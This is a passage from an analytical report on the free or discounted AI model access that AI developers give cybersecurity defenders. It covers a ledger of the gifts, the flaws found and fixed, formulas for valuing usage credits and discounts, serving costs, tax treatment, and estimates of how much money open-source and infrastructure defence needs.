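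OpenAI had tried something similar on a much smaller scale. After attacks on American water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, Daybreak access and technical assistance. OpenAI reports that teams used this help to review code and settings, develop patches and confirm the fixes while water service continued. This is better evidence than a count of flaws found, because it includes repairs. However, outsiders can't check OpenAI's account, because it did not name the utilities, count the fixes or publish how much of the $1 million was used.

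The ledger leaves out more than 35 products and services that other companies launched with Daybreak models built in, because those companies serve business customers. Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme for open-source maintainers, has its own row.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google has offered free security scans since 2016, long before Anthropic did. Its OSS-Fuzz service, run with OpenSSF, tests open-source programs by feeding them random data to trigger failures. Anthropic modelled OSS Scanner on OSS-Fuzz, according to Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*. The ledger lists OSS-Fuzz as a programme that began before 2023, with an unknown value.

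The value of Google's CodeMender agent is also unknown. The ledger already includes Microsoft's Azure credits for GitHub's fund but has no amount for Meta yet.

| Gift | Status | Face value | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April 2026 | "Up to" | $100 million in credits | Amount used, and share for companies able to pay |
| State and local governments, June 2026 | "Up to" | $15 million in credits | Amount used |
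| Defender Advantage Fund, August 2026 | Announced | $35 million in credits | Recipients and amount used |
| Critical infrastructure programme, October 2026 | Under way | | Credits and staff time |
| **Anthropic** | | **Up to $150 million** | |
| Help after attacks on water systems, 2026 | "Up to" | $1 million, mixed | Amount used |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, September 2026 | Announced | $1 billion, mixed | Amount used, and split between credits, discounts and staff time |
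| **OpenAI** | | **Up to $1.001 billion** | |
| Google's OSS-Fuzz and CodeMender | Under way | | Value |
| Meta | | | Any gifts |

OpenAI's $1 billion pledge is 87% of the face value in this table, so a comparison of the companies depends almost entirely on how much of that pledge defenders use.

### What defenders have found and fixed with the access

Glasswing has published the most results. They come from companies scanning their own software and from Anthropic scanning open-source projects. In the following table, a serious flaw is one that somebody rated high or critical, the top two severity levels.

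| Work | Found | Confirmed | Reported | Fixed | Installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 Glasswing partners, by May 2026 | Over 10,000 serious flaws | No joint figure | No joint figure | No joint figure | No figure |
| Mozilla, Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 | Own software | 271 | No figure |
| Anthropic's open-source scans, serious flaws, by May 2026 | 6,202 | 1,094 of 1,752 reviewed | 530 | 75 | No figure |
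| One US state government, by June 2026 | Over 40 | No figure | Own systems | No figure | No figure |

The figure of 10,000 flaws is the best known and one of the weakest. It is the sum of what partners reported to Anthropic after about a month, mostly about code that outsiders can't inspect, and Anthropic gave no total for repairs. Many repairs seem to have followed. One Palo Alto Networks release, for instance, had more than five times as many patches as usual. Mozilla's figure is the most useful because it counts flaws that were both found and fixed. It is also more than ten times the number Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

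Outsiders have checked more of the open-source results. Six security firms engaged by Anthropic did nearly all of the reviews. By May they had found that 91% of the supposedly serious flaws they examined were real, but only 62% were serious. The model's reports therefore overstated the severity of flaws quite often, which matters to a maintainer deciding what to fix first.

By November the firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they had reviewed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers won't fix. The firms also reviewed the most serious-looking findings first, so the rate may not hold for the nearly 32,000 candidates still awaiting review. The firms have an interest in keeping Anthropic as a client, but approving false findings would be risky because the maintainers will test the same claims.

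The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them to maintainers through the reviewed route. Some of the other 4,100 or so may be duplicates, or flaws that Anthropic reported separately without waiting for the review. But Anthropic says limited capacity has kept it from reporting many confirmed bugs, so some of the delay happens before maintainers receive a report.

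Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month, and maintainers patched about 100 a month. The patch count may be too low, because Anthropic can miss fixes that projects release without public notice.

Patches are the easiest results for outsiders to check, because anyone can read the repaired code. Anthropic also publishes a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each finding before it reveals the details. This lets outsiders confirm later that Anthropic hasn't changed the finding, but it doesn't prove that the flaw was real. Anthropic still has no count of installed patches, and it conceded in October that the Glasswing partners' work had not yet reduced cyber risk enough (Anthropic, 2026).

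### Whether access is the right gift

Only a developer can give early access to its best model. A foundation with $100 million in cash couldn't have bought Mozilla access to Mythos Preview in April. Without that access, Mozilla might have had to look for its 271 flaws at the same time as attackers with similar tools. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months.

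Organisations can also put model access to use quickly. An approved organisation can start a scan as soon as its account works, while a project hiring an engineer has to raise the money, advertise the job and train the person. Anthropic says that every Glasswing member was using the model on a large scale within weeks. Besides finding flaws, many members use it to write patches and check new code before release.

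Good reports can save maintainers time, too. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), Anton Arapov, who works on OpenSSL, said that Anthropic's raw reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better. He said that a working exploit lets an engineer verify the flaw immediately. In a test of an early version of OSS Scanner, professional testers examined 97 serious findings. They judged 85 good enough to report, 11 real but already known or repeated, and one invalid. A maintainer would still have spent time on the 12 that needed no new fix, but that is much better than dealing with the invented reports of 2025.

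One objection to credits is that they make defenders dependent on a single supplier. After the Glasswing credits run out, participants pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens to use Mythos Preview. A water utility that builds its security checks around Daybreak could likewise have to start paying in March 2027 or lose the tool. The developer also decides who qualifies and can change the rules. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into one tier of a larger, three-tier access programme.

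Dependence on free or subsidised models seems manageable, at least for organisations with some technical staff. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer help to American state and local governments, so a state could try both and keep its procedures simple enough to switch. Flaws fixed with a model's help also stay fixed after the credits expire. Dependence would be more harmful if a utility had dismissed its security staff because the model was free.

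The shortage of people to handle reports is a stronger objection, especially to OSS Scanner, which sends its reports without human review. Anthropic intends the service for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and have time for more. That rule is sensible, and projects can pause the reports or leave. But the volunteers who are furthest behind benefit least, because they first need someone to work through the reports they already have.

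Utilities can also face delays that more credits won't shorten. A model may find a flaw in a water pump's controller within minutes, but an engineer may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install the repair. Anthropic acknowledges that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". To measure how much training and hands-on support add, OpenAI could use the MS-ISAC pilot to give some members only Daybreak access and others access with that help, then count the fixes each group has installed by March 2027.

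## Putting a money value on usage credits

Usage credits can be measured by their face value, their cost to the donor, their value to the recipient, or the additional use they lead to. Suppose Anthropic gives a town $10,000 in credits. Running the model for the town may cost Anthropic much less than that. The town might have been willing to pay only $3,000 for the same use. Or it might have been about to pay full price, in which case the credits lower its bill without adding any defence.

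### From face value to the other measures

The calculation needs five quantities:

- F is the face value of the credits.
- u is the share of the credits that recipients use.
- c is the cost of serving a unit of use, divided by its list price. If a developer spends 40 cents on computing for each dollar of use, c is 0.4.
- d is the share of the use that recipients would have bought anyway.
- w is what recipients would have paid for the use, divided by its list price.

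Unused credits cost the donor almost nothing and don't help the recipient, so every measure except face value starts from F·u, the list price of the credits recipients used.

Recipients would have paid full price for the share d, so the donor loses a dollar of revenue on each dollar of that use. It would have had to run the model for them either way, so its computing bill doesn't change. On the remaining share, 1 − d, the donor loses no sale and pays only for the computing. Adding the two parts gives the donor's cost:

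Donor cost = F·u·[d + (1 − d)·c]

The other two formulas are simpler:

Recipient value = F·u·w

Additional use at list price = F·u·(1 − d)

The numbers below are illustrative and don't describe a real programme. F is $100 million, u is 0.6, c is 0.4, d is 0.25 and w is 0.5.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Face value | F | $100 million |
| Donor cost | $60 million × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4) | $33 million |
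| Recipient value | $60 million × 0.5 | $30 million |
| Additional use | $60 million × 0.75 | $45 million |

The values of d and w must be consistent with each other. Recipients would have paid $15 million for the quarter of the use they planned to buy anyway. The remaining $15 million of their $30 million benefit is the value to them of the other $45 million of use, or a third of its list price. Half of their benefit is therefore money saved on bills, which they can spend on something else, such as an engineer's wages.

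Recipient value is the best rate for converting credits into cash, because these recipients would have been just as happy with $30 million in cash. But it is a poor measure of public benefit. A volunteer who maintains a widely used library may be unable to pay anything for a scan, yet fixing one serious flaw it finds could protect millions of people.

### Which assumptions matter most

This table gives the donor's cost for different values of u and c, with F still at $100 million and d at 0.25:

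| | c = 0.15 | c = 0.4 | c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0.2 | $7 million | $11 million | $14 million |
| u = 0.6 | $22 million | $33 million | $42 million |
| u = 1 | $36 million | $55 million | $70 million |

Making c four times as large roughly doubles the donor's cost but doesn't change recipient value or additional use. Raising the share used, u, from 0.2 to 1 multiplies all three by five. The share used therefore matters most, and donors could easily publish it because they already meter use to bill their other customers.

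Public evidence on u is limited. The 8% figure from the final round of the AI Cyber Challenge leaves out the credits that teams used to prepare.

The value of d matters most in deciding who should get the credits. In the example, increasing d from 0.25 to 0.75 raises the donor's cost from $33 million to $51 million and cuts additional use from $45 million to $15 million. If d is zero, the donor's cost is only $24 million and all $60 million of the use is additional. Credits therefore cost the developer less and add more defence work when they go to a town that could never have paid than when they go to a large company that was about to become a customer.

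### What it costs to run the models

Outsiders had to guess at serving costs until October 2026, when Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, became available. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.29 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That is 15 cents for each dollar of revenue, down from 88 cents a year earlier. For 2024, The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* reports a gross margin of minus 94%, meaning that serving customers cost almost twice what they paid.

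OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports leaked audited figures and says the Financial Times verified them. *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (Jacobs) uses the same documents to give a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, or 57 cents per dollar of revenue. *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (The Decoder) cites an adjusted gross margin of 33% for the same year, which implies 67 cents. The difference is probably because the adjusted margin includes costs that the accounts put elsewhere.

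| | Serving cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $1.94 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $0.88 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $0.15 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $0.60–0.72 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $0.57–0.67 |
| OpenAI, first quarter of 2026 | $0.61 |

The last figure comes from a gross margin of 39% in The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. With these costs and the example's other assumptions, $100 million in credits would cost Anthropic about $22 million and OpenAI about $42 million, and recipients would value either gift at $30 million. OpenAI would therefore help recipients more by giving them the $42 million in cash, while Anthropic would spend less by giving credits than by giving $30 million in cash. These results depend heavily on w. If recipients valued the credits at 80% of list price, credits would be the better gift from both companies.

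The average cost across all customers is only a rough guide to the cost of a donation. Some customers get discounts, so list prices are higher than the average price paid, and c should be slightly lower than the figures in the table. But Anthropic also pays fees to the cloud companies that resell its models, including Mythos Preview. It records these fees under sales and marketing, and Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* reports that they made up most of that category's $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026. Counting the whole category would raise Anthropic's cost from 15 to 34 cents per dollar. That is too high for a donation because the category includes advertising, but some of the fees may also apply to donated use.

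There is also an argument for including research in the donor's cost. *Anthropic's S-1*, from the finance newsletter OnlyCFO, points out that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The company has to keep paying for new models to have anything to sell. Counting half of its research spending (a share the newsletter calls arbitrary) as a cost of revenue would reduce the gross margin to about 55.5% and raise c to about 0.45. But Anthropic would have trained the same models without giving any credits, so research should be left out of the donor's cost unless the donor built a model especially for defenders.

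### Converting credits into work

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* gives Mythos Preview prices of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. With four input tokens for each output token, the average price is $45 per million, so $100 million buys about 2.2 trillion tokens. A scan of a large program might involve much more reading than writing, and at 20 input tokens per output token the same money would buy about 3.4 trillion.

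*Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research company Sacra, describes a search of biological data in which about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours. At $45 per million tokens, that search would cost about $9,500, so $100 million would pay for more than 10,000 like it. A security scan might need far more or far fewer tokens.

The choice of model can change these totals enormously:

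| Model | Price per million tokens, input and output | Tokens for $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | $25 and $125 | 2.2 trillion |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 and $50 | 5.6 trillion |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 and $20 | 13.9 trillion |

The figures in all three rows are based on four input tokens per output token. A weaker model may need more tokens to find the same flaw, or may miss it, so the 13.9 trillion tokens aren't necessarily worth more to a defender than the 2.2 trillion. Recipients can make credits last longer, because Anthropic charges less for text the model has already processed and for batches of work that can wait.

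Because prices change, a donor should publish token counts for each model as well as dollars. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic told investors price cuts and discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. After a price cut, a defender's unspent dollar credits buy more work, though their face value stays the same. If the gift is a fixed number of tokens, the cut lowers its face value without changing how much help the defender gets.

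### Half-price access for governments

In September 2026, OpenAI and the US government's purchasing agency announced a discount for federal, state, local and tribal governments. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) sets out the terms, which run from October 2026 to the end of 2028. OpenAI waives the licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, and halves its usage prices. It will also approve every verified government body to use Daybreak Blue at half price. The more specialised Daybreak Red stays at full price.

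Daybreak Red is therefore an ordinary sale, and most of the general discount supports office work. Only the discount on Daybreak Blue and any training for defenders clearly count as outside defence. This distinction matters because about 23 million public employees are eligible. Free licences for all of them would have a list price of more than $9 billion over 27 months, but an unused licence costs OpenAI almost nothing.

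A discount also needs a different formula, because the donor gets some money back. Let L be the list price of the use and p the share of it that recipients pay, which here is 0.5:

Donor cost = L·[d·(1 − p) + (1 − d)·(c − p)]

Recipient value = L·(w − p)

If governments use $100 million of Daybreak Blue at list price, the ledger's discount column will show $50 million. Suppose again that they would have bought a quarter of this use at full price. OpenAI then loses $12.5 million on that quarter. For each dollar of the remaining use at list price, it receives 50 cents and spends c on serving. With c at 0.6, close to OpenAI's recent average, it loses another $7.5 million, so the discount costs it $20 million in total. But if its serving costs fell to Anthropic's level of 0.15, the offer would leave OpenAI nearly $14 million better off.

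A profitable discount can still help a state that couldn't afford the full price. But it is weak evidence of generosity, because a company might well make the same offer just to increase sales. OpenAI says the agreement builds on its $1 billion pledge to defenders but doesn't say whether the discounts count towards that sum, so adding them to it could count the same help twice.

### Free trials that win customers

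The formulas also leave out what recipients buy after their credits run out. In the original example, the donor's cost was $33 million. Suppose the free period leads recipients to buy $20 million of use that they wouldn't otherwise have bought. With c at 0.4, the donor makes $12 million on those sales, and its net cost falls to $21 million. New sales of $55 million would cover the whole cost.

Anthropic has good reason to expect some customers to increase their spending. Its net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much. However, those customers had chosen to pay, and a town with a fixed budget is unlikely to increase its spending in the same way.

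Later sales reduce the donor's net cost but not the help that defenders received, so the ledger should record those sales separately and leave the value to recipients unchanged.

### When computing capacity is scarce

Anthropic's cost of 15 cents per dollar of use applies only if it has spare computing capacity. In its amended filing, Anthropic said it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", as quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. If donated use displaces a paying customer's, the donor loses the full list price, so c is effectively 1 and the credits in the example cost $60 million, whatever the value of d.

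A developer can avoid turning customers away by renting more computers at short notice. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its total computing bill, and said it "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under long contracts. If short-term capacity cost three times as much, for example, c would rise from 0.15 to 0.45 and the credits would cost about $35 million. A developer could also free up capacity by cutting back its own research. Anthropic, for example, uses less than a third of its computing to serve customers. This would slow the developer's research, and it is very hard to put a price on that delay.

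Scarcity can also be temporary. A computer that would otherwise be idle overnight costs little extra to use, so donors could offer more free use at quiet times for the same cost. Recipients might not mind waiting a few hours for a routine security scan, but they would during an attack.

Larger gifts of credits are more likely to displace paying customers. Glasswing's $100 million in credits is less than 1% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, so it probably displaced few. OpenAI's $1 billion pledge is much larger relative to its sales, at 9% of the $11.4 billion it would earn in six months at its first-quarter rate. Its sales have probably grown since, and part of the pledge is training and support, but a programme of that size could still compete with customers for computing capacity.

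### A model that is not on sale

Anthropic had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available when it launched Project Glasswing, according to Notebookcheck's *Apple and Microsoft join Anthropic in new $100 million AI security project*. The company therefore set a price for a model that ordinary customers couldn't buy access to. If it had doubled the price per token, the credits needed for the same work would have had twice the face value.

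The price of a similar model on open sale offers a check on the credits' value. According to Sacra, Mythos 5.1, a later restricted model, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 costs 40% as much per token as Mythos Preview, so the tokens that $100 million buys at Mythos Preview's price would cost $40 million at Fable 5.1's. This comparison leaves out the value of early access. If recipients would have paid more than the list price for early access, w is greater than 1 and the recipient value could exceed the face value.

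d should be above zero, even though nobody could have bought Mythos Preview without joining the programme. Some participants would have kept paying Anthropic for a weaker model if they hadn't got a better one for free, and those lost sales are part of the donor's cost. The ledger should use the price of the nearest model on sale as a low estimate, keep the donor's price as the face value, and record the dates of early access without a dollar value. Anyone who wants to value the early access could ask participants what they would have paid for a month of it.

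### How accounting and tax rules treat donated services

Under American accounting rules, a non-profit records donated services as income only if they help create or improve an asset, or if they require specialist skills that it would typically have to buy. It records them at fair value, roughly the price in an ordinary sale. Under rules that took effect in 2021, it must also list donated goods and services separately from cash and explain how it valued them. For widely sold models, fair value should be close to what other customers pay, so a foundation could record credits at $1 million even if it would have paid only $500,000 for them. A model that is not on sale has no obvious fair value. Accountants may also disagree on whether credits are a service or a right to use software.

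US tax law values donated credits closer to the donor's cost. A company can't claim a charitable deduction for the value of services it gives away, but it can usually deduct the wages and computing bills as business expenses. If donated use priced at a dollar costs 15 cents to serve, the gift lowers taxable profit by about 15 cents. Non-profits don't count donated services as contributions on their federal tax returns, so adding up those returns would not give a total for credits.

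Credits can leave a recipient owing cash, because the terms of OpenAI's cybersecurity grants make recipients responsible for any tax. A maintainer who owed 20% tax on $10,000 of credits would need $2,000 in cash, and wouldn't be allowed to raise it by selling the credits.

Companies can put a value on non-cash gifts when they need to. Anthropic's third-quarter accounts include $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Reporting how many credits defenders have used should be easy compared with calculating those charges. The charges can't count as outside defence in the ledger unless the causes that received the money are known.

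### A reporting form for donors

A donor can fill in most of the form below from its billing records. The estimates of d and w should come from an independent survey of recipients, because a donor would like to report high values for its gifts. Recipients also have a reason to say they couldn't have paid, since that may get them more credits. Comparing recipients' spending with that of similar organisations on a waiting list would give a better estimate of d.

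Some developers will not want to publish c because it would reveal their profit margin. They could publish a range instead and have an auditor confirm it. The example column uses the same illustrative $100 million programme, with Mythos Preview's prices.

| Entry | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | Face value, dates, and whether it is a ceiling | Up to $100 million, April to December |
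| Amount used | List price of use so far, by type of recipient | $60 million |
| Work done | Tokens read and written, by model | 1.07 trillion read, 0.27 trillion written |
| Paid by recipients | Total, if the offer is a discount | $0 |
| Serving cost | Computing and reseller fees for all donated use | $24 million |
| Use they would have bought | Survey or waiting-list estimate, at list price | $15 million |
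| What they would have paid | Survey estimate for all the use | $30 million |
| Early access | Date access began, and date a similar model went on sale | April, September |
| Later sales | Recipients' purchases in the following year | Not yet known |
| Staff help | Hours of training and technical support | 5,000 hours |
| Overlaps | Other announcements that include the same help | None |

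## Estimating how much money defence needs

Published estimates of how much money defence needs range from tens of millions of dollars to more than $100 billion, mainly because they cover different things. One is a budget for ten security projects, and another is the cost of repairing all the open-source software behind the internet.

The money needed for defence can be measured as three amounts. The first is the total worth spending, whoever pays. The second is the part of that total due to AI, which is smaller because many towns ran old and poorly protected software long before 2023. The third is the part that requires gifts or public money, which is also smaller than the total because some organisations, such as banks, can pay to update their own computers.

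### Costing the tasks

The most direct method is to list the jobs, work out how many people each one needs, and add up the cost of employing them. OpenSSF's *The Open Source Software Security Mobilization Plan* (2022) did this for ten projects after a meeting at the White House. The projects fall under three goals:

| Goal | Main projects | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent flaws | Training, digital signatures, safer programming languages | $26.5 million | $13.4 million |
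| Find and fix flaws | Scanning tools, audits, an emergency team | $30.6 million | $58.0 million |
| Get fixes installed | Lists of the components in each program, safer download systems | $11.3 million | $8.1 million |
| **Total** | | **$68.4 million** | **$79.5 million** |

The two years total about $148 million. OpenSSF thought the true figure could be 50% higher or lower, which gives a range of $74 million to $222 million. The second-year figure is probably too low even on OpenSSF's own assumptions. It includes no amount for the component lists, and it seems to leave out a one-off $10 million for digital signatures that appears elsewhere in the plan.

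According to the Linux Foundation (2022), Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware pledged over $30 million, about a fifth of the plan's $148 million cost. OpenSSF's members also said in an informal poll that they were already spending over $110 million on open-source security. The plan was meant to add to that spending, so the $148 million was an estimate of the extra need in 2022, not the total.

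The main weakness of this method is that small teams of experts had to guess the price of each job within a few weeks. For example, they budgeted $42 million a year to audit 200 projects and fix the problems found, or $210,000 per project. Alpha-Omega's audits in 2025 cost about $20,000 each, though the planned audits may well have been much more thorough.

A simpler sum starts with the people who maintain the software. Suppose 1,000 critical projects each need two more engineers, at $200,000 a year:

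1,000 × 2 × $200,000 = $400 million a year

OpenSSF assumed that a skilled employee costs $300,000 a year including overheads, which would raise the total to $600 million. The total depends much more on the number of projects. OpenSSF wanted to audit 200 critical projects but to track risks in 10,000. At $300,000 per engineer, two engineers per project would cost $120 million a year for 200 projects and $6 billion for 10,000. Some large projects already have paid security staff, so giving every project two more engineers would waste some of the money.

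A fund also couldn't hire 2,000 suitable engineers at once. In 2022, OpenSSF's members employed nearly 100 people who worked only on open-source security. OpenSSF expected hiring to take three to six months for most teams, and possibly nine, and called hiring perhaps the largest risk to the plan's goals. A $400 million fund might therefore spend much less than that in its first year.

### What AI has added to the work

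OpenSSF drew up its budget before AI made flaws easy to find. It set aside $15 million in the first year for scanning tools and experts to help maintainers use them, and less than $3 million for an emergency team. Today the emergency team would probably need a much larger share.

We can estimate the added work from the encryption library OpenSSL. It received a little over 400 reports of flaws in 12 months, and 43 led to a published security notice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. At the 2025 rate of about nine messages a month, it would have received 108. If each of the 290 or so extra reports takes an engineer one to three days, and an engineer works 220 days a year, OpenSSL needs between 1.3 and four more engineers. At $300,000 each, they would cost $0.4 million to $1.2 million a year.

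If the 200 most critical projects each got as many reports as OpenSSL, the added work would cost $80 million to $240 million a year, but few projects get that many. A lower estimate counts only Anthropic's reports, which averaged about 650 a month between May and November 2026. Handling those would take 35 to 106 engineers and cost $11 million to $32 million a year. Neither estimate includes Anthropic's backlog of nearly 32,000 candidate flaws still awaiting review in November. If most are real, clearing them could cost another $40 million to $130 million.

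*Patching all security relevant open source software*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates the cost of a far more ambitious proposal to have AI systems find and patch every flaw in the software behind the internet, so that a hostile AI could not exploit them. Its middle estimate is $1.9 billion. It gives a 5% chance that the cost would be below $31 million and a 5% chance that it would be above $168 billion, so the top of the range is more than 5,000 times the bottom.

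Such a wide range also makes the average misleading. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average cost is about $60 billion, but the chance of spending at least that much is only about one in ten. All of these figures are a poor basis for a budget. The post's warning about the burden on maintainers is more useful, since they would have to check all the patches.

Installing the fixes costs even more. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) reports that IBM and Red Hat modelled a flaw in JAXB, a tool that Java programs use to exchange data. They estimated that 285,000 business applications might use a vulnerable version. If the owners of each application fixed it separately, the work would take 5.7 million hours and cost $712.5 million, assuming 20 hours per application at $125 an hour.

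IBM and Red Hat sell a service that reduces this work, so they have a reason to make it look expensive. But even at two hours per application, the total would be $71 million for a single flaw. Most of this cost falls on businesses that chose to use the software and can afford to update it, so it doesn't belong in a fund for volunteers. The cost is still a good reason to pay maintainers for careful fixes that are easy to install.

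### Starting from losses

Task budgets give the price of a job without showing whether the job is worth doing. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, start instead from what an organisation expects to lose. Their model has five quantities:

- t is the chance of an attack.
- λ is the loss if an attack succeeds.
- v is the chance that an attack succeeds with today's defences.
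- z is extra spending on security.
- S(z) is the chance that an attack succeeds after that spending.

The expected loss before any extra spending is E = v·t·λ. The organisation should choose the z that gives the largest net benefit:

Net benefit = [v − S(z)]·t·λ − z

It should therefore keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb found that, for two families of formulas for S, the best amount is always less than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss.

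Suppose a successful attack would cost a hospital $10 million. The chance of a serious attack in any year is 20%, and half of such attacks would succeed, so the expected loss is $1 million a year. In the simplest of Gordon and Loeb's formulas, some amount h halves the chance of success, and spending twice as much cuts it to a third:

S(z) = v·h / (h + z)

The best spending is then √(h·E) − h, or zero if that is negative. The answer depends on how well security spending works:

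| Spending that halves the risk | Best spending | Share of expected loss | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $174,000 | 17% | $224,000 |
| $250,000 | $250,000 | 25% | $500,000 |
| $500,000 | $207,000 | 21% | $707,000 |
| $1 million | $0 | 0% | $1 million |

With this formula, the best spending never exceeds 25% of the expected loss. The 37% figure is therefore a ceiling, and treating it as a target would be a mistake. In the last row the hospital should spend nothing extra, even though it expects to lose $1 million a year, because the available security measures cost more than they save.

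The model can also show how much AI adds to the best level of spending. If AI doubles the chance of an attack and h stays at $250,000, the best spending rises from $250,000 to $457,000, so AI adds $207,000. If AI tools also halve the cost of defence, the best spending is $375,000 and AI adds $125,000. If defensive tools are very cheap, the hospital should spend less than it did before AI. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends the model over several periods and also finds that a new technology could reduce the best level of spending.

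### When the 37% ceiling fails

The ceiling holds whenever S is log-convex, which means that each extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by at most the same percentage as the dollar before. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) credits this result to Baryshnikov and Lelarge, who proved it independently.

The reason takes only a few lines. Let r be the rate at which the last dollar reduces the remaining loss, R. At the best level of spending, that dollar saves exactly one dollar, so r·R = 1. Earlier dollars worked at least as well, so R is at most E·e^(−rz). Putting the two together gives:

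z/E ≤ r·z·e^(−rz)

The right-hand side has the form x·e^(−x), which is never larger than 1/e.

Some security spending does not follow this pattern. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructs cases that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but in which the best spending is close to 50% of the expected loss. If he relaxes one technical condition, it can approach 100%. In these cases, each dollar removes nearly as much risk as the one before, until a fixed sum has removed almost all of it. For example, if a water utility could remove a $1 million expected loss only by replacing a controller for $900,000, it should spend the $900,000. Gordon and Loeb note that fixed costs can push spending above their ceiling.

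They also say that their model is not meant for national assets or catastrophic losses. It assumes that the organisation cares only about average outcomes, while most people would pay extra to avoid a disaster. It also covers one organisation at one moment, but a flaw in a shared library can let attackers into thousands of organisations in the same week.

The original model counts only the organisation's own losses. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes an extension that includes harm to others. Suppose the attacks on the hospital also cause an expected $3 million a year of harm to patients and neighbouring hospitals. The total expected loss is then $4 million, and with h at $250,000, spending $750,000 is best for society. The hospital would choose to spend only $250,000, so the other $500,000 is a reasonable estimate of what governments or donors should add.

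### How good the loss figures are

All these calculations need an expected loss, and surveys are a poor source of one. Gordon and Loeb cite a 2001 survey in which losses averaged over $2 million per organisation. That average covers only the organisations that gave an estimate, which may have lost more than the rest.

A few very large losses can also account for almost all of the average. If 99 companies lose $10,000 each and one loses $200 million, the average is about $2 million. Applying the 37% ceiling to that average would allow each company to spend up to about $740,000, which is 74 times what each of the 99 lost. If the $200 million answer is a typing error, the average could be about 200 times too high.

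Surveys miss undetected attacks and much of the harm to people outside the company. Past losses are also of little use for predicting the damage from attackers with much better tools. Multiplying a national total for cybercrime losses by 37% would therefore give a poor estimate of how much money defence needs. The method works better for a single hospital that knows what a week without its computers would cost.

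### Water, hospitals and local government

Public budgets are another possible guide. The US infrastructure law of 2021 provided $1 billion over four years for state and local cybersecurity grants, or $250 million a year on average. That is about $2,800 a year for each of roughly 90,000 local governments, enough for less than a week of work from a specialist who costs $200,000 a year. Many small towns would do better to share a specialist than to hire their own, so the per-government average understates how useful the funding was.

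The main problem with using budgets to estimate need is that they record what legislators agreed to spend. An estimate based on federal spending would have fallen after the recent cuts in federal support, even though states and towns then needed more help.

A sector assessment is a better starting point. It counts the organisations that lack basic protection, such as tested backups and someone who installs updates, and prices what is missing. The numbers in this example are assumptions about the United States, chosen to show the arithmetic:

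| | Organisations that need help | Extra staff for each | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small water utilities | 10,000 | A quarter of a specialist, $50,000 | $500 million |
| Small hospitals | 1,000 | Two specialists, $400,000 | $400 million |
| Small local governments | 20,000 | An eighth of a specialist, $25,000 | $500 million |

If the number of organisations and the cost per organisation could each be half or double these values, the total for water utilities could be anywhere from $125 million to $2 billion. A survey of a few hundred utilities would narrow that range considerably and cost very little by comparison. The table also leaves out equipment, which could be the largest cost for a utility whose pump controllers are too old to update.

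Most of this need has little to do with AI, because a utility with no one to install updates was already easy to attack. AI adds the cost of having to do the same work faster. If utilities now have to patch within hours, as the National Cyber Security Centre's Peter Haigh advised, they need someone on call at night and at weekends. The cost of those extra shifts would be a fair measure of how much AI adds to the need.

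### What open-source software is worth

Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, quoted in Willison (2025), estimate the value of widely used open-source software at $4.15 billion on the supply side and $8.8 trillion on the demand side. They estimate that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist.

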